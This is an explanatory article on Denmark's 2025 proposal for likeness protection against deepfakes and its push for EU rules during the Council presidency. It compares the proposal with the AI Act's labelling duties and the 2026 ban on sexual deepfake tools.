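# Caroline Stage Olsen, Denmark's 2025 EU presidency and the proposal for Europe-wide protection against deepfakes

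## The Danish proposal to protect faces and voices

In June 2025 the Danish government and six other parties in parliament agreed on a law that would let people demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their face or voice from online platforms. The proposal came from the Ministry of Culture, under Jakob Engel-Schmidt, though it is sometimes credited to Caroline Stage Olsen, the minister for digital affairs. A few days after the agreement, Denmark began a six-month presidency of the Council of the European Union and used it to urge other countries to adopt similar rules.

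The proposal mainly targets deepfakes, which are realistic images, videos or sound recordings, made or altered with AI, that appear to show real people saying or doing things they did not. Its central rule, likeness protection, would forbid sharing realistic digital imitations of a person's appearance, voice or similar traits without that person's consent.

Both ministers belonged to the Moderates (Moderaterne), one of the three governing parties. Stage Olsen had been minister for digital affairs since 29 August 2024, according to the Danish Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Minister for Digital Affairs*. The government chose to amend copyright law, which was the responsibility of Engel-Schmidt's culture ministry. Mondaq's *The Danish Copyright Act* records that he announced the plan on 24 April 2025 by inviting the other parties to negotiate. When they reached agreement in June, he said he was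 proud to tell citizens that they had a right to their own body, voice and facial features, according to DKNyt's *Ny aftale skal bremse demokratisk problematiske deepfakes*.

The Council is where ministers from the member states negotiate and vote on EU laws. Its presidency passes to a new country every six months, and that country chairs most of the ministers' meetings. The presiding government can steer debate towards subjects it cares about, but it cannot make other governments agree or propose EU laws itself. The power to propose laws belongs almost entirely to the European Commission, the EU's executive. Denmark raised the issue early. By 8 July 2025, it had asked the other member states whether the EU as a whole needed similar protections for artists and performers, according to *Denmark seeks views on bill to protect individuals from digital reproductions* (Preiss, 2025). The question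 was narrower than the Danish plan, which covered everybody.

### The agreement of 26 June 2025

The agreement is a two-page paper from the Danish Ministry of Culture, *Værn mod deling af digitale efterligninger af personlige kendetegn* (2025) ("Protection against the sharing of digital imitations of personal characteristics"). The governing Social Democrats, Venstre and Moderates made it with the Denmark Democrats, the Socialist People's Party, the Conservative People's Party, the Red-Green Alliance, the Social Liberals and the Alternative. Together, these parties cover most of the Danish political spectrum. Liberal Alliance did not join, and one of its members later asked the minister difficult questions.

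The parties argued that people would soon be unable to tell real footage from manipulated footage, which at worst would become a problem for democracy. They also argued that performers stood to lose from tools that let almost anyone copy their voice and looks. The agreement therefore includes a general protection for the whole population and a separate one for performers' artistic work. Satire would remain legal, because the law had to respect the right to freedom of expression in the European Convention on Human Rights.

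The Danish Ministry of Culture sent out a first draft, *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om ophavsret*, for comment from 7 July to 21 August 2025, and planned for the law to take effect on 31 March 2026. On 31 October 2025 Denmark submitted a revised version, with the start postponed to 1 July 2026, through the EU's TRIS procedure, which requires member states to let the Commission and each other comment on certain draft rules before adopting them. Denmark missed that date too, and in October 2026 a new culture minister, Zenia Stampe, was putting forward a bill, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026).

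### What the draft would forbid

The Danish Ministry of Culture's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, which went to the Commission with long explanatory notes, would add a Section 73a making it unlawful to publish, without consent, a realistic digitally generated imitation of someone's personal physical characteristics, including appearance, voice and movements. The rule would cover imitations made with ordinary editing software as well as those made with AI. An imitation counts as realistic if people are likely to confuse it with the real person. Neon green skin and pink eyes would normally rule that out, but discreet fangs or elven ears might not. A painted portrait falls outside the rule however good the likeness, because people would not mistake it for footage.

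For the same reason, the rule would usually also exclude an imitation that is clearly labelled as artificial. Someone humiliated by a labelled deepfake may therefore get little help from Section 73a and would have to rely on other laws.

Consent must be voluntary, specific, informed and unambiguous, much as in EU data protection law. The person can withdraw it at any time, but that affects only future publication. In a dispute, the publisher must prove consent. The protection covers every natural person, including foreigners, and lasts until 50 years after the year of death. The ministry chose that term partly to spare surviving relatives, and rejected permanent protection as too great an intrusion on free expression. The rule applies only to publication, so showing a fake video at a private party would be legal. News media could also show an existing deepfake where their coverage requires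 it.

The exception for satire is the hardest part to apply. An imitation that is mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche or criticism of power or society needs no consent, unless it amounts to misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. The ministry's examples of such misinformation are realistic deepfakes of a chief of police calling for vigilante justice and of a well-known person urging the public to make particular large financial transactions. In a video, the joke should be clear from both the picture and the sound, because people often watch with the sound off. Publishers could not use their failure to realise the danger as a defence.

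Justitia, a Danish legal think tank, objected during the consultation that "misinformation" has no clear definition in Danish law. The Culture Committee of the Folketing, the Danish parliament, raised this concern with the minister in Folketinget's *Spørgsmål 29* (2025) ("Question 29"). In the version sent to the Commission, the word means untrue, misleading or erroneous information that could harm someone's life, health, reputation or property. This definition is broad and could cover satire, much of which is deliberately untrue. Whether satire is protected therefore depends mostly on whether viewers can recognise it as satire. The ministry accepts that the clearer this is, the more likely the satire is to be protected, even if it would be misinformation when taken literally.

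A separate provision, Section 65a, would cover performers. Danish law already stops people from recording a performance, or publishing the recording, without the performer's consent, but it does not stop them from imitating one. The ministry pointed to the growing number of tracks on music services that contain one-to-one digital copies of singers' voices and compete with the singers' own releases. The new section would require consent for such copies, while tribute bands and legitimate cover versions would stay legal. It protects the performance more than the person, so a fake television interview with an actor would fall under the general rule.

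### How a takedown would work

The agreement was mainly meant to trigger an existing EU procedure. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU regulation that sets online platforms' duties on illegal content, has a procedure called notice and action. Anyone can report illegal content to a platform, which must then decide whether to remove it. But the DSA leaves the definition of illegal content to other EU laws and national law, and the Danish rule would fill this gap.

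If a fake video on a social network shows a schoolteacher in Aarhus insulting her pupils, she can send the platform a notice. *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes*, Karttunen's briefing for members of the European Parliament, explains that Article 16 of the DSA requires such a notice to set out precisely, and with enough substance, why the content is illegal. Without the new rule, she might cite the Danish Criminal Code's provision on identity theft, but that requires improper manipulation and intent, neither of which is easy to show from outside. With the new rule, she can simply state that the video shows a realistic imitation of her, that the public can see it, and that she did not consent.

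The platform must then assess the notice and decide. The Danish DSA regulator or the Commission can fine it for neglecting its duties under the DSA, for instance by ignoring the notice, but not for having carried the video. Denmark stated in the European Commission's *Notification of a draft text from a Member State* (2025), the public notice of the Danish draft, that it was imposing no additional obligations on platforms, only increasing the amount of content that people could report to them as illegal. The teacher could also go to court, where a judge would have a new power to order the video removed from the platform.

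Performers would have a second form of protection under the Danish rules that implement Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which makes content-sharing platforms liable for infringing material their users upload.

The proposed rules are designed to get content removed, and they would do little to the person who posted it. Sharing a deepfake in breach of them would bring no fine or prison sentence. The teacher could seek compensation, but only under the ordinary Danish rules on damages, which means suing someone she may be unable to identify. A performer would have a firmer claim, to payment for the use as well as damages. Existing criminal law would still apply. Identity theft, for example, already carries a fine or up to six months in prison, so the worst cases could be punished even though Section 73a has no penalty.

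The rules would also apply only in Denmark. The agreement acknowledges that content taken down there may remain visible to users of the same platform in other countries. Karttunen expects the largest platforms to comply by geo-blocking, which hides content from users in one territory. The teacher's neighbours would no longer see the video, but a cousin in Malmö still could, unless Swedish law gave some other ground for removing it. Because Section 73a also protects foreigners, a Spanish actor could use it to have a deepfake hidden in Denmark, but it would not help the actor in Spain.

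The protection would reach across borders only if other countries, or the EU as a whole, made the same content illegal, which Denmark could not achieve by redrafting its own law. This gave the government a practical reason to seek Europe-wide rules just as it took over the Council presidency. Engel-Schmidt made the case to other governments.

### The dispute over copyright

A copyright act seems an odd place for these protections, because copyright covers original works and a person's face is not a work they created. The copyright in a portrait normally belongs to the photographer, not the sitter. The Danish government wanted to protect interests that fall under personality rights, the legal rights that protect a person's image, voice, name and privacy.

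Bernt Hugenholtz, a Dutch professor of copyright law, made the main objection in *Deepfake Bills in Denmark and the Netherlands*, published on the Kluwer Copyright Blog on 6 August 2025. He argued that copyright and the related rights of performers exist to create markets in which people pay to use content, not to keep it out of circulation. So, in his view, a law that gives everyone such an exclusive right in their own features treats deepfakes as "a new licensing opportunity", when legislators are worried about harm to privacy, reputation and public trust. Hugenholtz would use privacy law to address the harms to privacy and reputation, and media or election law to protect public trust. He did think it made sense to give performers control over digital replicas of their performances.

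In its explanatory notes, the ministry says the new rights are "not to be designated as copyright" and that Section 73a creates a personal right, which adds to the unwritten principles Danish courts already apply to the use of people's images. The ministry also proposed renaming the law the "Copyright etc. Act", which it had not done in the July draft. It kept Section 73a in the act because the section is closely related to the new protection for performers, and because the act already governs much of the material from which people make digital imitations. *Deepfakes*, a guest post on the legal blog The IPKat, likewise concludes that placing the protection there does not make it an actual copyright.

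Hugenholtz's objection was about how the right works, so renaming the right does not answer it. The draft partly supports him. The notes say that people may transfer by agreement both their consent and the right to later use of the imitation, and the protection lasts 50 years after death. Both features look more like property than privacy. But a person can withdraw consent, and the ministry kept Section 73a out of Danish copyright law's collective licensing system expressly because these traits are so closely tied to personality. Collective licensing would apply to Section 65a, the performers' right. The proposal therefore most resembles a market in its protection of performers, where Hugenholtz minds this least, and his objection has less force against the general rule than against the bill as a whole.

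He also objected, on more practical grounds, that victims already have plenty of remedies, including image rights, data protection law and criminal law. He cited a 2022 study for the Dutch Ministry of Justice, which found that existing Dutch law was sufficient and that the real difficulty was enforcing it against anonymous offenders. Karttunen reports that other experts also expect the Danish approach to add little, while Danish lawyers have welcomed the greater certainty it would give victims. The Danish plan partly addresses the enforcement problem, because victims can send a notice to the platform without identifying the offender. But data protection and criminal law can already support such a notice. Section 73a would make the notice easier to justify, but only in Denmark.

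On 14 October 2025, at the request of Katrine Daugaard of Liberal Alliance, the Folketing's Culture Committee asked the minister to comment on Hugenholtz's article and to explain the apparent paradox of using a law that promotes sharing to prevent it, in Folketinget's *Spørgsmål 26* (2025). The committee also asked whether the minister expected performers to license deepfakes of their own work, in Folketinget's *Spørgsmål 30* (2025), and whether the government had considered better enforcement of existing rules instead, in Folketinget's *Spørgsmål 31* (2025). The Folketinget entry for Question 26 is marked "Ikke besvaret" (not answered). The nearest thing to an answer is the explanatory notes that went to the Commission seventeen days after the question.

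## What Stage Olsen and Engel-Schmidt each asked of Europe

On 16 July 2025, just over two weeks into the presidency, Engel-Schmidt called on the EU to adopt rules like the ones Denmark was planning. "Everyone in Europe should have the same rights that we are introducing in Denmark," he said, according to MLex's *Develop deepfake protection for individuals, Danish minister urges EU* (2025). At the European Parliament the same day, Stage Olsen said she wanted to protect minors online and make Europe's digital economy more competitive. The Parliament's summary of her remarks does not mention deepfakes.

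### The hearings of 15 and 16 July 2025

When a country takes over the presidency, its ministers go before the Parliament's committees to explain their priorities. The European Parliament's *Danish Presidency debriefs EP committees on priorities* (2025) briefly summarizes each appearance.

On 15 July, Stage Olsen told the internal market and consumer protection committee that Europe needed more investment and less red tape. She said the presidency would pay special attention to minors by firmly enforcing the DSA, pursuing new rules on age verification and acting against addictive design. She also supported delaying parts of the AI Act. The next day, she told the industry, research and energy committee that the two priorities were digital competitiveness and protecting minors online. Members asked her about Europe's dependence on foreign technology companies and the DSA's effect on free speech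 and privacy.

On 16 July, Engel-Schmidt told the culture and education committee that using people's images, voices and other personal features in deepfakes or lifelike imitations should be prohibited. He also wanted the EU to update its copyright rules for AI so that rights holders would get either fair payment or the best possible terms for licensing their work.

The news service Agence Europe covered the same hearing. In *Danish Presidency of EU Council to work on vocational training*, Paquiry reports Engel-Schmidt saying that AI should not be able to "photocopy an artist" without consent. This sounds narrower than the Parliament's version, which is not limited to artists. He probably made both points, since in his public statement that day he spoke of protecting both citizens and artists.

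The Parliament's summaries give each minister only a few sentences, so Stage Olsen could have mentioned deepfakes in passing without the summary including it. But Engel-Schmidt was clearly the one who presented likeness protection to the Parliament as a priority.

Engel-Schmidt promised in his statement that Denmark would push for a European discussion, but he was not presenting a draft EU law. According to Paquiry, he told the committee that he wanted to "lay the foundations for good regulation in this area".

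The Danish EU Presidency's official programme, *A strong Europe in a changing world* (2025), does not mention deepfakes or a right to one's likeness in its chapters on telecommunications, competitiveness or culture. According to the closest passage, in the competitiveness chapter, copyright law must evolve alongside technology and the presidency will support efforts to deal with copyright and AI. Engel-Schmidt used almost the same words about copyright at the hearing, then went further by asking for a ban on imitations. Stage Olsen kept much closer to the programme, whose telecommunications chapter already covered harmful content, addictive algorithms, digital competitiveness and simpler rules.

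### The September conference on copyright

Engel-Schmidt's ministry held a conference on copyright and artificial intelligence on 18 September 2025, as part of the presidency's agenda. *Denmark Leads EU Push to Copyright Faces in Fight Against Deepfakes* (Fleck, 2025) quotes him telling reporters there that if every citizen could deepfake or copy artists' work, "you take the livelihood away from the artistic community". This is an argument for the part of the Danish plan that covers performers. He had made a broader case when he first proposed the law, promising its protection to "ordinary people, public figures, artists, politicians and everyone else", according to Artisten's *Minister of Culture*.

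Rights holders had a practical reason to like his approach. Thomas Heldrup of the Danish Rights Alliance, which enforces creators' rights online, told Fleck that platforms such as Meta and TikTok did not recognise personality rights as grounds for removing content. He expected a rule in the copyright act to give his members the best chance of getting imitations removed. This helps explain why a plan about AI and online platforms came from the culture ministry.

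On 18 September, Stage Olsen opened a cloud and AI festival in Copenhagen, according to the Danish Ministry of Digital Affairs' published list of her official activities in 2025 (*Åbenhedsordning*, 2026). The list does not include Engel-Schmidt's conference. His campaign later led to a sentence on digital replicas in a declaration by European culture ministers, described by the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026).

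### How the two campaigns may have become confused

A Euronews article published in the week of the July hearings covered both agendas. In *EU should simplify its AI Act and digital rulebook, says Danish minister*, Kroet (2025) interviewed Stage Olsen about cutting back digital regulation. Stage Olsen said there were "no sacred cows" and that all 27 member states should look for rules to simplify. Kroet mentions deepfakes only in the last paragraph, reporting that Engel-Schmidt had announced on Wednesday that he was seeking support across Europe for stronger protection.

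Kroet gives Engel-Schmidt's name and office correctly. But because the article is about Stage Olsen, a hurried reader could think both campaigns were hers.

The same paragraph wrongly states that Denmark had already adopted a bill making it illegal to share digital imitations of people's characteristics. Denmark had only the political agreement, under which the Danish Ministry of Culture was to introduce a bill in the winter of 2025/26.

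Other headlines would not have helped readers tell the two ministers apart. MLex's headline about Engel-Schmidt and Euronews's headline about Stage Olsen both refer to an unnamed "Danish minister". Fleck's headline and heise online's *Denmark wants to strengthen personal rights against deepfakes* credit Denmark, although both articles quote Engel-Schmidt. Someone who remembered only that Denmark was campaigning against deepfakes might reasonably guess that the digital minister was in charge. This could plausibly explain the mistaken credit, but nothing proves that it does.

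### What Stage Olsen pursued

Stage Olsen's main cause was age verification. On 14 July, the day before her first hearing, she spoke at the Commission's headquarters beside Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner. The Commission was launching guidelines on protecting minors under the DSA, together with a pilot of an age verification app. In her speaking notes, *Digitaliseringsminister Caroline Stages talepapir* (Stage, 2025), she compared the internet to a nightclub with no bouncer, where children get in by saying they are over 18.

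She cited a study by a Danish civil society organisation, which found that 48 percent of children had a social media profile before the age of 10 and 94 percent before they turned 13. Seven in ten Danish minors had claimed to be older than they were to get into a digital service. She promised to look immediately at a national minimum age for social media, and hoped that every EU country would get an age verification app. The notes do not mention deepfakes, but they include the standard warning that the spoken word takes precedence.

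The following day she told the internal market committee her plans, Kroet (2025) reports in *Denmark seeks stronger platform rules to protect minors online*. She wanted a stronger legal framework, which she said could help make age verification tools mandatory. One possible route was the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law the Commission was preparing. Denmark would also seek a joint declaration on minors at an informal meeting of ministers in October and follow it up with a workshop in Brussels by the end of the year.

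She got her declaration on 10 October 2025, at a meeting she hosted in Horsens, Jutland. The Danish EU Presidency's *The Jutland Declaration* (2025) has signatories from 25 EU countries, Iceland and Norway. Estonia and Belgium were the only member states that did not sign, according to MLex's *25 EU countries back Danish statement on stronger protection for children online* (2025). Most signatories were digital ministers or their deputies, but Germany's family minister signed alongside its digital minister. Ireland's signatory, Patrick O'Donovan, was responsible for both culture and communications.

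The signatories called for effective, privacy-preserving age verification on social media and other digital services that pose a significant risk to minors. They also wanted action on design features that keep children online, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and "streaks" that reward daily use, and better regulation of certain loot boxes in video games. They were more cautious about a "digital majority age", below which children could not use social media, and said only that assessments of the idea could help. The declaration gives the Commission political direction but creates no legal duties. In the Danish Ministry of Digital Affairs' *European ministers support Danish declaration on better protection of children online* (2025), Stage Olsen said she was proud of the wide coalition behind it.

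The declaration does not mention deepfakes, AI-generated images or anyone's right to their own likeness. It mentions artificial intelligence only in the name of the AI Act, which the ministers list among the laws that protect minors. They say that children risk meeting "illegal, harmful and extremist content" every day, which could include deepfakes, but their remedies mostly concern who can use a service and how companies design it.

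These measures would have done little for Marie Watson, a Danish video game streamer whose story appears in Arab Times' *Denmark eyes new law to stop AI deepfakes* (2025). In 2021, an unknown Instagram account sent her one of her own holiday pictures, altered to make her appear naked. She was already an adult, so checking her age would not have prevented this. Engel-Schmidt's rule could have helped her get the picture removed if the sender had also published it.

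Stage Olsen continued to work on digital child protection after the declaration. Her list of activities includes a press appearance on 7 November about a Danish agreement on the subject, and a presidency conference about it in Brussels on 20 November.

Stage Olsen's call for enforcement of the DSA could have helped Engel-Schmidt's agenda, because likeness protection depends on platforms acting on the notices they receive. Danish experts told Fleck that takedown requests to large platforms rarely work. One of them, Ask Hesby Holm of Digital Accountability, called the notice and action duties "very opaque". Firmer enforcement might therefore make the Danish right more useful to victims of all ages, but in July Stage Olsen argued for enforcement as a way to protect children.

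### Her ministry's work on deepfakes

The digital ministry had dealt with deepfakes before Engel-Schmidt announced his plan. In November 2023 Mia Wagner, then digital minister, answered a question about them from the Danish parliament's digital committee. Wagner (2023) pointed to coming rules under which any company or private person who created a deepfake would have to disclose that AI had generated it. This disclosure requirement would not give the person shown a right to have the deepfake removed.

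The Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, a unit inside the ministry, then studied how deepfakes spread in Denmark during the 2024 European Parliament election. Its report, *AI-kloner og falske valgplakater* (2025) ("AI clones and fake election posters"), came out in February 2025, when Stage Olsen was minister. It covered Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X, and found five deepfakes and 14 "cheapfakes", which people make by simpler means, such as slowing down a video or using basic image editing.

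Accusations of fakery were far more common than fakes. The fact sheet by the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati counts 3,517 posts, videos and comments in which users discussed whether something was fake, 654 of which mentioned deepfakes or AI-generated content. In 69 cases, users suspected or claimed that genuine news stories were fake. Some people used "deepfake" as an insult, including a commenter who wrote that a candidate must be an AI-generated deepfake because no real person could be so stupid.

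The centre concluded that a single political deepfake seemed to have limited effect, but that many together could weaken trust in democratic debate, and it expected the problem to grow. The parties behind the June agreement shared this worry, so the study gives some support to one of their arguments, though five deepfakes is a small number. The likeness rule would probably not have covered most of the cheapfakes, because people usually shared them to mock politicians rather than to deceive, and the Danish draft generally permits satire.

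The centre's recommendations also differed from Engel-Schmidt's. It wanted politicians and news media to be open about their use of AI, and said that social media companies and the makers of deepfake tools had a special responsibility to limit the loss of trust. The fact sheet contains no proposal to require people's consent for imitations of them, and no statement from Stage Olsen.

In an Elektronikfokus report on misinformation, Stage Olsen complained that social media had largely become a megaphone for the noisy few, which distorted debate because only some views were represented. She was discussing the power of the platforms, not imitations of people.

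None of these records contains a statement by Stage Olsen on likeness protection, though she may have made one elsewhere. On 26 June 2025, the day of the political agreement, her list of activities includes an "AI Talk" at the headquarters of DR, the Danish public broadcaster, where the agreement could easily have come up. She also attended joint meetings of parliament's culture and digital committees on 26 February and 17 December, but the list does not give their subjects. She had begun maternity leave by 20 January 2026, when Christina Egelund became acting minister, according to the Danish Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The minister*.

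Engel-Schmidt was the minister who announced the plan, negotiated it and took it to Europe, and Folketinget sent him its questions about the draft. Stage Olsen belonged to the same party and to the government that put the plan forward, so she can fairly be counted among the politicians whose side backed it.

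## The AI Act's transparency rules and what likeness protection would add

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, obliges professional users of AI to tell viewers that a deepfake is artificial. This rule, which Mia Wagner described to the Danish parliament in 2023, has applied across the EU since 2 August 2026. It gives the person imitated no say in whether the deepfake appears. The Danish proposal is based on that person's consent, but it would usually not cover a clearly labelled deepfake.

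### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 sets separate duties for the company that supplies an AI system (the "provider") and whoever uses it professionally (the "deployer"). Providers of systems that generate images, video, sound or text must put a machine-readable mark in the output so that software can detect it as AI-made. The mark is not required when the AI only helps with standard editing or does not substantially change the material.

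A deployer who makes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), people must be able to see or hear the label without special tools, at the latest when they first come across the content. The provider's hidden mark is not enough, and neither is a notice in the terms of use. If people are likely to start watching a video partway through, the deployer should repeat the label where possible.

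The AI Act defines deepfakes more broadly than the Danish draft defines imitations. It includes objects, places and events and, on the Commission's reading, even people who do not exist but plausibly could. A company that advertises with an invented but lifelike customer may therefore have to label the content, although it has copied nobody. The Danish draft is broader in that it also covers fakes made with ordinary editing software. The AI Act's test is whether, regardless of the deployer's intentions, the content would falsely appear authentic or truthful to the audience the deployer could reasonably expect, including any children or elderly people.

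A lighter rule applies to deepfakes in works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. The deployer must still disclose them, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. The European Commission interprets "evidently" strictly. An altered image that puts a politician in a scene clearly meant to mock a policy qualifies, but a fake image of celebrities doing things they never did, with no satirical or fictional purpose, does not. If the audience might be unsure whether something is satire, the ordinary rule applies.

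For victims, the biggest gap is private use. The AI Act places no deployer duties on people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activity, and the Commission's guidelines say this exclusion covers deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and spread on social media. According to heise online's *AI Transparency*, the draft guidelines would have required a label on private content that could influence political opinion once someone distributed it on social platforms. The final guidelines omit that condition. People who regularly earn money from their posts count as professionals, and the provider's marking duty applies whoever uses the tool. The EU's Court of Justice, which has the final say on the AI Act, could still interpret the exclusion more narrowly.

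People who merely pass on someone else's deepfake and platforms that host it are not deployers either. The Commission only encourages them to preserve the label.

National authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking these rules. The limits are lower for small firms. Anyone can complain to the authorities about a missing label, but a complaint under Article 50 won't help against a deepfake that is properly labelled.

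### The dates and the code of practice

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of Article 50 began to apply on schedule on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, gave providers whose generators were already on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the amendments entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the original deadline. Deployers got no extra time, but they do not have to label deepfakes generated before 2 August.

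The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version of a voluntary code on 10 June. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have since judged the code adequate, according to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Companies that sign the code can follow it to show that they comply. Those that don't sign must show compliance another way and may face more requests for information. The Commission names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories to the first section, and Getty Images, Lenovo and Lufthansa among those to the second. The code is still open for signature.

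Anja Bechmann, a Danish professor of media studies, chaired the working group on labelling. Aarhus University's *AU professor leads development of new EU code to ensure transparency* cites a report she contributed to, which the Danish digital ministry published in February 2025. The report found that Danes did no better than random guessing at telling AI-generated images from others. This is a good argument for labels, but Bechmann also pointed to research showing that labels can create needless distrust and that people ignore them when they contain too much information.

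### A labelled video under both sets of rules

Suppose a gym in Odense, without asking a former member, clones her voice and publishes a lifelike video in which she seems to recommend its personal trainers. The video shows the words "made with AI" throughout and opens with a spoken notice that says the same.

The gym has met its disclosure duty under the AI Act, and nothing in Article 50 lets the woman veto the video. Marie Seck and Magdalena Maier of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, made a similar criticism in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (2026). They argued that the labelling duty does not effectively prevent sexual deepfakes and offers the people in them no redress. Under the Commission's guidelines, a label cannot make an otherwise unlawful deepfake lawful, but the woman needs some other law to stop the video.

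Section 73a, the general rule in the Danish draft, would require her consent, but it usually excludes clearly labelled imitations because viewers are unlikely to mistake them for the real person. A label that satisfies the AI Act may therefore also exempt the video from the Danish rule. If a court found that a particular label still left viewers confused, her lack of consent would decide the case. This protection is weaker than Engel-Schmidt suggests when he speaks of a right to one's own body, voice and facial features.

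The Danish rule would add much more if someone cropped out the label and reposted the video. The AI Act places no labelling duty on that person, because they did not use AI to make anything, but under Section 73a they would need the woman's consent. A former boyfriend who made an unlabelled fake of her and posted it from his personal account would also need her consent, although on the Commission's reading Article 50 does not require him to label it. The Danish rule would let her demand its removal through the DSA's notice and action procedure.

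Data protection law already helps her against the gym, whether or not the video has a label. The video contains information about an identifiable living person, so the gym needs a legal basis for using it and must tell her what it is doing. Consent is only one possible basis, so she may have to dispute the gym's reasons. In Denmark, data protection also ends ten years after a person's death, compared with 50 years in the Danish draft.

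Suppose a professional comedian parodies the advertisement, giving the woman's cloned voice an absurd sales pitch, and adds no label. Under the Danish draft's exception for parody, the comedian would not need her consent unless the video was seriously harmful misinformation. The AI Act would still require disclosure, because its lighter rule for satire changes only how the comedian discloses the deepfake. The comedian would be exempt only if the intended audience would not take the video for real, because it would then not count as a deepfake. An amateur who posted the same parody for fun would probably break neither rule.

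### What Stage Olsen thought of the AI Act

Stage Olsen discussed the AI Act several times in 2025, mostly its effects on companies. In April, Jeppe Søe, an independent member of the Danish parliament, asked whether the EU should pause its AI rules and include them in the "fitness check", the Commission's review of digital legislation. She replied on 9 May that the act's overall structure and principles were good, and that she hoped the review would cover it (Danish Ministry of Digital Affairs, 2025). She was open to simplifying the act, and to later start dates if the technical standards were not ready in time.

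Alexander Ryle of Liberal Alliance then asked her about Siemens' call for a moratorium. In her answer of 21 May (Stage, 2025), she saw no need to change the act's basic principles, because it regulates certain uses of AI rather than the technology itself, a main Danish priority in the negotiations. She repeated that she would accept a delay if the standards were late, but thought a moratorium would create more uncertainty when companies needed clear, common rules.

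By July she was putting more weight on simplification. More than 40 European chief executives had just asked for a two-year pause, and she told Kroet that the Commission's planned simplification package should cover both the AI Act and the DSA. If there was room for fewer reporting demands, she said, "it would be stupid not to do so". She denied that this had anything to do with American criticism of the rules, and said that everyone operating in Europe had to follow them. *GDPR, AI Act top priorities for Danish minister in EU simplification push* (Brandstätter, 2025) reports that on 10 October, the day of the Jutland Declaration, she said the package should make the AI Act and the EU's data protection regulation more coherent and easier to apply across member states. This was consistent with her answers in May, when she had already accepted both simplification and a limited delay.

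The EU later adopted such a delay. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and from August 2027 to August 2028 for others, partly because the standards were late.

Her views on the AI Act do not reveal what she thought of likeness protection. In her 9 May answer she also wrote that the focus should be more on applying and enforcing existing rules than on new legislation, which might suggest that she would oppose a new European right. But two months later she was asking for a stronger legal framework on age verification, so she was open to new rules when she thought them necessary. She could also want both less paperwork for companies and more rights for people whose faces and voices others imitate. The European Union combined these aims in the 2026 amendments, which postponed duties for companies and banned AI systems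 that make sexual deepfakes.

### The 2026 ban on sexual deepfake tools

The ban followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Seck and Maier describe how users created and shared large numbers of sexualised deepfakes of women and girls after Grok gained picture-editing features in late December 2025. France and Spain pressed for a ban, reportedly with support from Germany and Slovakia, and the Council's Cypriot presidency added it to the governments' negotiating position, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council includes ban on AI*. Denmark's presidency had ended by then. The European Parliament also wanted a ban, and negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, according to *Can the EU stop 'nudification' apps?* (Batista Cabanas, 2026).

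Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or sound showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

A provider breaks the rule if it offers a system intended for this purpose. It also breaks the rule if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from the system without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and correct misuse. The second condition matters for general image generators, whose makers could otherwise say they never intended such use. Deployers break the rule only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material.

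A system designed to make sexual images can remain legal if the people in them consent, but its provider needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent. Seck and Maier had warned that such checks could threaten privacy, especially for sex workers.

The ban covers much less than the Danish proposal. It would not affect the gym's video, a fake political speech or a cloned singer. Seck and Maier pointed out that the drafts might not cover many of the Grok images, such as those of women in bikinis. The final text still excludes partial nudity that does not reveal intimate parts. The Danish rule could cover a realistic bikini deepfake if someone published it without consent.

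The ban can also stop a company from offering the tool before anyone has published an image, whereas Section 73a applies only to publication. The ban makes no exception for labelled images. But it gives the person shown no new right to have an image removed, and it probably does not apply to someone who makes such an image privately, since the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes purely personal use. Criminal law may apply if that person shares the image. From 2027, an EU directive on violence against women, which does not bind Denmark, will require member states to criminalise making manipulated sexual images and sharing them with the public.

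The amending regulation leaves people free to use remedies under national law to protect their image, privacy and dignity. The ban therefore does not prevent a national rule like Denmark's, but people outside Denmark would still depend on what their own governments adopted.

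## How other governments and the European Commission responded

In November 2025, ministers from 26 of the 27 member states signed a declaration that people must have protection against digital replicas made without their consent. Denmark's approach to providing that protection had much less support. Several governments told the Danish presidency that deepfakes raised problems beyond copyright, and in February 2026 the Commission advised Denmark to protect faces and voices through another kind of law.

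### The declaration of 4 November 2025

Engel-Schmidt hosted Europe's culture and media ministers in Copenhagen on 3 and 4 November. On the second day, they agreed on the *Declaration on the necessity of culture and media as a safeguard* (Danish Presidency of the Council of the EU, 2025), which is mostly about heritage, independent media and foreign interference. It ends with seven guiding principles, the last of which reads: "Our citizens must be protected against digital replicas of their personal characteristics without consent."

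Like the Danish plan, this principle depends on consent and covers everyone, not just performers. But it doesn't specify whether the protection should come from EU or national law, or whether it should be a copyright rule, a privacy right or a criminal offence. Governments could therefore sign it whether they wanted to jail people for sharing deepfakes or copy Denmark's approach. It also makes no exception for satire.

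The declaration has no legal force and does not oblige anyone to legislate. Foged (2026) describes it as a joint statement from an informal meeting in *Declaration on the necessity of culture and media as a safeguard*, a note for the European Audiovisual Observatory. Ministers cannot pass EU laws at such meetings.

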